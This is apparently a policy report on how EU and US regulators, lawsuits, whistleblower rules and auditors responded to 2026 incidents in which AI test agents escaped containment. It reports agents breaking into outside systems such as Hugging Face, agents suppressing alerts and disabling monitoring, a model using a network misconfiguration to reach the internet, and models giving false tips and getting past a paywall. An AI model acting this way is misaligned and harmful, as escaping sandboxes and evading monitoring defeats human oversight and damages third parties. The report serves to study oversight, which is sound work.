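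Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's briefing fell within that limit, and Anthropic's may have. It is unclear whether either briefing counted as a formal report. The duty to report had applied since August 2025. The Commission couldn't yet fine companies for neglecting it but would soon be able to, so both companies also had an interest in good relations with the Commission.

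### Whether the Act covers a model in a test

Both companies' agents were being tested when they broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers who dispute the Commission's authority argue that this exemption covers the tests. They read the Act as applying only to models already on the market, which would exclude a model that does damage during an internal test.

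A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a different view. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act begins to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. In the official's view, this happened with Hugging Face.

This reading fits the apparent purpose of the exemption, since an experiment that stays in the laboratory doesn't affect anyone outside. But a developer has to assess and reduce risks before an escape for that work to be useful. If the Act applies only once the model gets out, it is hard to say which duty the developer had already broken. The developer would have to report the incident afterwards, but OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission.

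In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans described a broader theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would cover the decisions that mattered, such as OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on 7 July. But it is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the rules do not apply during testing.

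The Commission's own guidelines, which METR quotes, give it a better argument. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its main training run and includes all later work on the model, before or after release. The developer must assess systemic risk continuously from the start of that run. The Code likewise covers models during development, and it calls for sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to stop a model from copying itself out. It also counts a version without safeguards as the same model as the version on sale.

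On this view, the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face case may deserve different treatment. GPT-5.6 Sol was a product, so testing a less protected version of it was arguably part of a marketed model's lifecycle. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The critics' argument is strongest for the prototype, because the Act may not apply to a model that will never be sold. But the prototype was also the more capable of the two, and a rule that excluded it would exempt some of the models that most need oversight.

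The guidelines and the Code cannot settle the matter, because the guidelines give the Commission's own interpretation of the Act and the Code is voluntary. Article 92 slightly supports the Commission's position. It provides for talks with a developer about its internal testing, which suggests legislators expected the AI Office to take an interest in such tests. But a right to ask about the tests does not determine how developers must run them. If the Commission fines either company, the EU's courts will probably have to decide.

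A company could also object that its tests went wrong before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission can answer that the duties had already applied for almost a year by then, and that only who could enforce them changed in August. The objection is weaker for anything a company did or failed to do after 2 August, including its answers to the requests.

### When an escape is a serious incident

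Even if the Act covers the tests, it may not treat what happened as a serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that leads to death, serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition fits the July events badly. An AI system is a product or tool, such as ChatGPT, built around a model, while the duty falls on the model's developer. The Code's chapter states that it covers models, not systems. A model that breaks out of a test may never have been part of any product, so its developer could argue that no system failed. The Commission could reply that an agent with software tools and a task is already a system, even if nobody sells it.

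Hacking is also missing from the Act's list of harms. The Code does mention it, and its reporting deadlines depend on what the model led to:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model's theft of its own weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules

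The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter says that the Act's definitions prevail over its own wherever they conflict. A developer could therefore argue that a break-in is reportable only if it also caused one of the harms in the Act. Stolen login details and a few hundred exposed database rows might not qualify as serious harm to property. But the Code says that its terms should serve the aim of reducing systemic risk, and a company that signed it accepted a deadline written specifically for cyberattacks. That makes it awkward, though not impossible, for the company to argue later that a cyberattack by its own model was not reportable.

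Europe's definition is still much broader than California's, since a single case of serious harm to property can qualify, including when a developer loses control of a model. But neither law handles early warnings well. Under the Code, a near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. A near miss may oblige a company to revise its Model Report, and the company must include any related pattern of near misses when it reports a serious incident, but a near miss alone does not start a reporting deadline. OpenAI's agents had probably caused only a near miss when they took control of an internal service in early July, six days before they attacked Hugging Face.

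When a company has to report an incident, it must provide more information than California requires. It must describe the harm, the chain of events and its response, and later add an analysis of the root cause and of any safeguards that failed. It must also send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Where the inquiry stands

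The AI Office's scientific panel of outside experts held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and how far people can still monitor models, according to the European Commission. Punto Informatico reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the panel about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and outside evaluators.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained them a few days later at a meeting with four journalists in Lisbon. Both companies had answered the earlier requests and reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. (Bloomberg dates the questions about the incidents to October, so there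 may have been more than one round.) Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Information requests cannot uncover agent behaviour that a company has not noticed.

In its new questions, the Commission asks how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asks about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices is the most useful for finding out whether the law affects conduct, because a company has to name specific changes and can be fined for misleading the Commission about them.

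In November, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders in an open letter to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, such as their test results and computing power. According to Uuk's summary, their reason was that the Act's most demanding duties rest on these declarations. They also asked the Commission to use its full powers where needed, including running its own evaluations, imposing fines and removing models from the market. There is no public sign that the AI Office has yet used Article 92 to test any of the models involved.

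On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that this was still the position on 6 December. Bloomberg noted that proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

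No public evidence shows that the requests have led a company to delay, change or withdraw a model. The private briefings in July are the most likely case of EU law affecting what these companies did. The briefings affected when officials heard about the incidents, but not how the companies had run the tests.

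## Oversight through the board and the courts: California and OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has powers over OpenAI that are older than SB 53 and do not depend on its definitions. He can use charity law because a nonprofit controls the company, and consumer law because it covers misleading statements by any business. In 2025, he used charity law to obtain promises about how OpenAI's board would oversee safety. In November 2026, he used consumer law to sue the company over its escaped test agents.

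### What OpenAI promised in 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Ten years later it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, spent months reviewing the plan. They could have complicated or halted it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

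During the review, the two officials wrote to OpenAI's board about the deaths of people who had used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) quotes their warning that safe deployment would be "required and enforced by our respective offices". But Bonta told The San Francisco Standard that the method was up to the company: "We leave it to them for the how."

The agreement that followed, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, takes the same approach. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that what OpenAI had told the state about it was accurate and complete. The agreement specifies who oversees safety and what they may consider, but it contains no tests or thresholds.

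When the new corporation's directors deal with safety or security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain calls this restriction the most important concession the two states won. A director could still justify taking a risk by arguing that staying ahead of less careful competitors serves the mission.

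The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. It oversees the safety of model development and release across the whole company, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over what the corporation does on safety. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds. It can therefore stop a model that the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive have both cleared. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

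The agreement mentions halting a release but not halting training or tests, such as the one in which agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The committee could probably stop a dangerous test too, because its approval right extends to development.

OpenAI can't end the agreement without the Attorney General's consent, whereas it can rewrite its SB 53 framework on its own. However, the company must give the state advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which suggests it can make them if it announces them first. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement sets no fines.

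| What California receives under the agreement | When |
|---|---|
| The contract that gives the committee its approval right, with any material amendments | Promptly |
| Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | In advance |
| Meetings with senior managers of the corporation | Every three months, or more often as needed |
| Meetings with members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee | Twice a year |
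| Notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights to appoint directors or a move out of California | At least 21 days ahead |
| A public report on progress towards the mission | At least once a year |

Test results, internal warnings and safety incidents are not on this list. OpenAI promised "timely information about its operations" for the meetings, so Bonta's office could ask about them, but the company decides how much to volunteer. The state may also hire outside experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice.

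### Whether the committee can do its job

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, further testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that, besides the two delays the committee formally requested, its requests for more data held up models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that Kolter reported no pushback when the committee used its authority. Such delays are good evidence of oversight, but they can't be confidently credited to the agreement, because the committee's authority dates from September 2024, the agreement preserved its existing approval right, and the group could not establish when the delays took place.

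It is less clear whether the committee has the resources it needs. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the corporation, although the nonprofit had hired people for its grant-making. The committee's members are part-time directors, and judging whether hundreds of agents are properly contained takes time and technical help. OpenAI may have provided staff without announcing it, since the agreement entitles the nonprofit to reasonable services and personnel from the corporation for free.

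Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records the same requirement. After ten months, the company had not done so, but it had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, which Not For Private Gain considers a possible conflict of interest.

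Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned when the deal was new that the committee needed more independence to work effectively, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. A coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations later urged Bonta to reopen the deal because of evidence from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

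OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the July incident. It has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings or consulted it before the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. If nobody did, the committee's approval right had no effect when it might have mattered most.

### From preservation letters to a lawsuit

By early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird had directed OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter makes it legally dangerous for a company to destroy its records, so internal messages about the June and July alerts could later become evidence. The letter doesn't give officials access to those records.

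Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September. A press release from the California Attorney General dates the subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence, to the start of October, though some news reports date it to September. The subpoena covered cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, well beyond the Hugging Face case. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said at a conference in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

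The state alleges that OpenAI obstructed the inquiry. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, describes the company's answers as publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had said in October that it would provide information about the incident and its response. It maintains that it has cooperated constructively.

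If the state's description is right, the 2025 agreement had given it little insight into these incidents. Officials were entitled to quarterly meetings with senior managers, but they still had to subpoena OpenAI for information about its escaped agents, and then complained that most of what they received was already public.

### What California alleges and what it wants

The state makes two claims against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the corporation OpenAI Group PBC. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state alleges OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.

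The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim concerns how the company tests its models, so it does not depend on whether anyone was misled. It may be hard to prove because the known damage is modest and the state's case relies heavily on harm that might happen later.

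The complaint's caption and introduction do not mention SB 53, and neither do news reports of the two claims. The state could still raise SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But California has built its case mainly on laws that predate SB 53.

That choice has practical advantages for the state. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and consumer law can apply to misleading statements about voluntary policies as well as binding ones. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's binding Frontier Governance Framework largely applies to models released outside the company, whereas its voluntary Preparedness Framework also covers internal use. The promises most relevant to the July tests may therefore not be binding under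 SB 53.

California is seeking injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, along with the return of money gained through unfair competition and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If two defendants each committed eighty violations, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total would rise if a court counted each misleading statement, or each person who relied on one, as a separate violation.

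An injunction could matter much more. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, the state wants an order that would ensure OpenAI tests and develops its models safely. To enforce such a general order, a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires. OpenAI would then have to follow at least some rules that it could not change on its own. In SB 53, the legislature did not give state officials the power to impose such rules on developers.

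OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

Other companies have had similar trouble. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law on 12 November. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites reports that Anthropic models gave Philadelphia police a false tip and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Such incidents may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. They are a weaker answer to the charge that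 it misled the public, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own tests. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

### The company's own words as evidence

Much of the evidence described in the complaint comes from OpenAI. The state contrasts the company's assurances about strict controls and constant oversight with its later account of what happened. It also cites OpenAI's public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as proof that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, the best-known figure in the case. Bonta has called these "known incidents", but the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

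Bonta's case against OpenAI cites two findings that the company published while it was under investigation, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it reported that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

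The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. This wording, from the complaint's introduction, leaves unclear whether someone understood the warnings and carried on or whether poor monitoring caused them to be missed. The introduction also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will soon lead to catastrophic loss of control. That statement is about the general pace of AI development and doesn't show that a manager overruled a safety team member's objection to the July tests.

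Other plaintiffs rely more directly on dissent within the company. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a private suit over harm to a ChatGPT user, quotes safety researchers who warned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It alleges that chief executive Sam Altman overruled the safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week. The Florida Attorney General likewise alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. These cases concern ChatGPT's effects on users rather than cyberattacks, but the plaintiffs also use safety employees' warnings as evidence that management knew of the risks.

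### The federal demands

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating under a similar law, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

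Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Testimony could reveal things a company never wrote down, such as what an executive understood when approving a test. A demand for testimony does not mean the commission has found that a company broke the law.

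No federal equivalent of SB 53 is in force, so for now the commission has to look for a misleading claim or an unfair practice and cannot simply ask whether a developer followed its safety framework.

### Whether liability makes safety staff more or less influential

The threat of such cases could strengthen a safety team. If a company has told the public that its tests are contained, an employee who finds a flaw in the containment has also found evidence that the company's statement may be false. Executives who dismiss the finding in writing may later have to explain themselves to a court. According to Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews, American privacy officers gained influence in a similar way, because they could predict what the Federal Trade Commission would object to.

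Some of OpenAI's conduct fits this account. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its agents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters reported and Mint repeated. It published the unflattering research on monitoring in October and November, while already under subpoena from the state. If lawyers had taken control of everything its researchers said, OpenAI would probably have held those findings back.

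But the state then used the same publications in its lawsuit, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed. A company can avoid making false safety claims by improving its safety, but also by making vaguer claims or not finding out how safe it is. Employees who expect their emails to be quoted in a complaint may call instead of writing. The attorneys general's letter requires OpenAI to preserve its existing records of the intrusion, but it can't require anyone to create new ones.

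There is some evidence of this kind of caution too. If the state's account of the subpoena is accurate, OpenAI withheld detailed internal material from officials while publishing selected findings. Its witness at the August hearing was also careful about the legal meaning of "loss of control". None of this proves that safety staff now write less or receive less support, and they do not appear to have testified publicly about what the lawsuits have changed.

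Liability for misleading statements probably works best alongside a duty to disclose, because on its own it gives a company a reason to say less. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice limit how much a company can withhold by requiring reports on its models and their risks, and those reports must be accurate. But the reporting rules mostly did not cover the July events, so a company worried about lawsuits could have kept silent about a similar escape without breaking the rules. California's nuisance claim makes silence somewhat less useful, because dangerous testing can be a nuisance whether or not the company has told anyone about it.

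### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI made its largest operational changes before California sued. After the July intrusion, it stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed this work case by case. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

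Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the run because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The expanded monitoring alone increased the computing power needed to run the models it covers by an estimated 20 percent.

OpenAI also said that the breach was only one reason for its tougher rules, which were part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI set the Critical threshold itself, in a framework that was voluntary by then, so an internal standard seems to have affected a costly decision without legal force. The largest run restarted on 28 August.

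The new controls failed in September. A research model in training used a flaw in the configuration of the system that translates internet addresses to gain limited internet access, and reached an outside company's chatbot. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed in October without internet access. OpenAI had also set AI agents to attack its own research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

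In November OpenAI added a central system called Control Room that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt it. The models also stop if Control Room itself fails. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that runs agents must now be linked to an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work is safe enough to go ahead. This requirement may be the most important part for the safety team, because a researcher can no longer start such a job first and justify it later. How much influence it gives the team depends on who approves the cases and how often they refuse.

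On 18 November, two days after the state sued, OpenAI set out these practices together in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it can't yet be confident that a model in training will behave as intended. As employees and then customers get access, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on limits built into the surrounding system. OpenAI acknowledged that its requirements, including the safety reviews between stages, slow its releases, and said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

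The lawsuit cannot have caused changes that came before it. The subpoena came too late to explain the pauses in August and September, and OpenAI attributes the restructuring of its research systems to the Hugging Face incident. The second escape is enough to explain the 11-day halt and the decision to train without internet access. Legal pressure may have had more influence on the later paperwork. By November OpenAI had received questions from the European Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and California, and a company would want a written safety case to show investigators. A careful engineering team would also want one after two escapes, and no public evidence distinguishes between the two motives.

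## Information that does not pass through management: staff disclosures and outside auditors

California and the European Commission learned about the escaped test agents of 2026 mainly from the companies, their victims and the press. Regulators can also learn things that a company's management has not told them, either from employees, if they can report without losing their jobs, or from auditors who examine the company's records. California and the EU already protect some employees who report. Illinois is the only American state to require outside audits of frontier developers' safety work, and its requirement starts in 2028.

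### Which employees California protects

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. It also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. The protection applies even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it.

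Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, finds this definition unclear. Read broadly, it includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, but a narrow reading might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but a court may have to decide.

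Other employees have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of any law, including SB 53, to the government or a superior. It would protect a salesperson who reported a false statement in a system card, but not one who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

Many dangers fall into that gap because SB 53 prohibits so little. When OpenAI's agents took control of an internal service in early July, the law probably did not require the company to tell anyone. An employee who wanted to alert the state would have had to belong to the covered group and have reasonable cause to see a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a high threshold of casualties or damage. LawAI objects that nobody can calculate such a risk with confidence for technology this new. It compares SB 53 with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant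 harm to even one person.

Neither California law protects contractors or the staff of outside evaluation firms. The legislature removed contractors from SB 53 during negotiations, according to the California State Assembly analysis, although LawAI notes that AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* had hoped for broad rules and complained that legislators had "winnowed down" the text to certain people and certain threats.

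### What happens to a report

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in the covered group who has the power to investigate. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the state keeps these reports out of its public records. But LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when a reported danger involves no violation of law, and that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its conduct.

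Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must update the employee who made a report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A safety researcher's concern can therefore reach the board even if every manager in between objects.

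Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. If they were covered employees and had used the anonymous channel, OpenAI would have had to give the directors their warning and its response within about three months. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether any director saw the emails.

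LawAI points out that an employee may use the channel in good faith but is protected from retaliation only with reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could lose both anonymity and legal protection. Anonymity may also be hard to keep in a small team where only two or three people know enough about a subject to have written the report.

An employee who sues must show that the protected report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. A judge can grant a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees.

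The state penalty is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is the greater threat, but the employee, who may have just lost their job, has to be willing to sue.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed the company to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026) recounts in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that two days later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion.

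OpenAI and the three former employees disagree about why they were dismissed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni reported hearing that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email, and replied that IT staff had failed to remove access needed for an earlier task. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

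Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but state attorneys general had told OpenAI in August to preserve everything about the intrusion, so the company had a legitimate reason to object if the chats concerned it. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge.

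SB 53 would probably not protect the researchers if OpenAI dismissed them for talking to METR or Redwood, even if they had accurately described a catastrophic danger, because the law does not list either organisation as a recipient of protected disclosures. They would have a better claim if they had raised such a danger with their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for breaking its information rules. None of the three researchers appears to have sued under SB 53.

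The researchers warned OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. The warning could still be right even if no one was dismissed for raising concerns, because employees who don't know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal may avoid all such conversations.

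Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to chief executive Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and wanted a promise that OpenAI would not fire employees for sharing safety information. They also noted that OpenAI had answered an earlier letter on 31 August without mentioning the two employees who had warned its executives about monitoring. The new letter cites *The New York Times* for the executives' reply. Fifteen state attorneys general had already called on OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

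Koch and two co-authors, who between them have worked inside a frontier developer and helped AI whistleblowers, argue that the dismissals show the danger of letting companies police themselves. They treat the three researchers' account as more settled than it is, but their argument about voluntary oversight does not depend on it, because OpenAI alone decided which of its staff could talk to the evaluators and what counted as saying too much.

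### Known use and the companies' own channels

There is no public record of a report under SB 53's whistleblower section leading to an investigation or changing a company's decision. This is only weak evidence that nobody has made such a report, since the reports are confidential.

The best-known California lawsuit over retaliation at an AI developer relies on law older than SB 53. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in June 2026, claiming that the company fired him for trying to put guardrails on Grok (Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026)). The claims listed at the front of Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) begin with the general whistleblower statute and do not include SB 53's whistleblower section. Kim may have lost his job before that section took effect, or his lawyers may have preferred an older law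 that covers every employee.

Anthropic has a separate channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is voluntary, so breaking it does not in itself violate SB 53, and an employee who noticed a missed test might otherwise have no formal way to complain. In March, Anthropic published revised rules on reporting and retaliation that add ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help employees who are unsure, but it does not involve anyone outside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The New York Times* that the company also has internal channels for safety issues.

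Outsiders have little independent evidence of how well these channels work. Most public accounts come from company spokespeople or former staff with a grievance. David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, left after more than three years and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company fixes safety problems only after they emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed to fight for change but found it nearly impossible at the company's pace. This is one person's judgment, though Robinson's job was to explain the company's safety work to the public.

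### Europe's channel

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, eight months before it could fine the developers of general-purpose models. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them, so the tool is open to many people whom SB 53 leaves out. People who use the tool don't have to show that a catastrophe is likely.

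The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which officials can ask whistleblowers follow-up questions without learning who they are. The AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, states within 14 whether the matter falls under its authority, and within three months, or six in exceptional cases, reports what it has done.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. Before then, their main safeguard was confidentiality. The directive may not help an engineer in San Francisco much, because American courts would normally handle a dismissal there. Many of the people who know most about OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests work in the United States, so anonymity may still protect them better.

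Other members of the public have fewer options. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints form requires people to identify themselves and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain about that developer, but must give their names.

The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received through the tool. Officials learned of some AI incidents from the press, so they evidently did not hear of every case through the tool first.

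New York's Attorney General has also asked AI workers to come forward through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* notes that the office can already act on such reports under data security and hacking laws, before the RAISE Act takes effect in January. Staff handling the reports would have some technical support, because the state's new AI unit will provide expertise for investigations across the office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

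### Who appoints the auditor and who grants access

Whistleblowers tell officials what they happened to see, while auditors can look systematically, but only at what the company or the law makes available. "Auditor" refers to several different jobs in AI safety, and how each is arranged affects how much outsiders can rely on the result.

| Who checks | Who appoints them | Who pays | Who grants access | Example |
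|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | The company; the auditor reports to the board | The company | The company, in principle without limits | The head of internal audit that the EU's Code suggests |
| Contracted evaluator | The company | The company or the evaluator's own funders | The company, by agreement | METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI |
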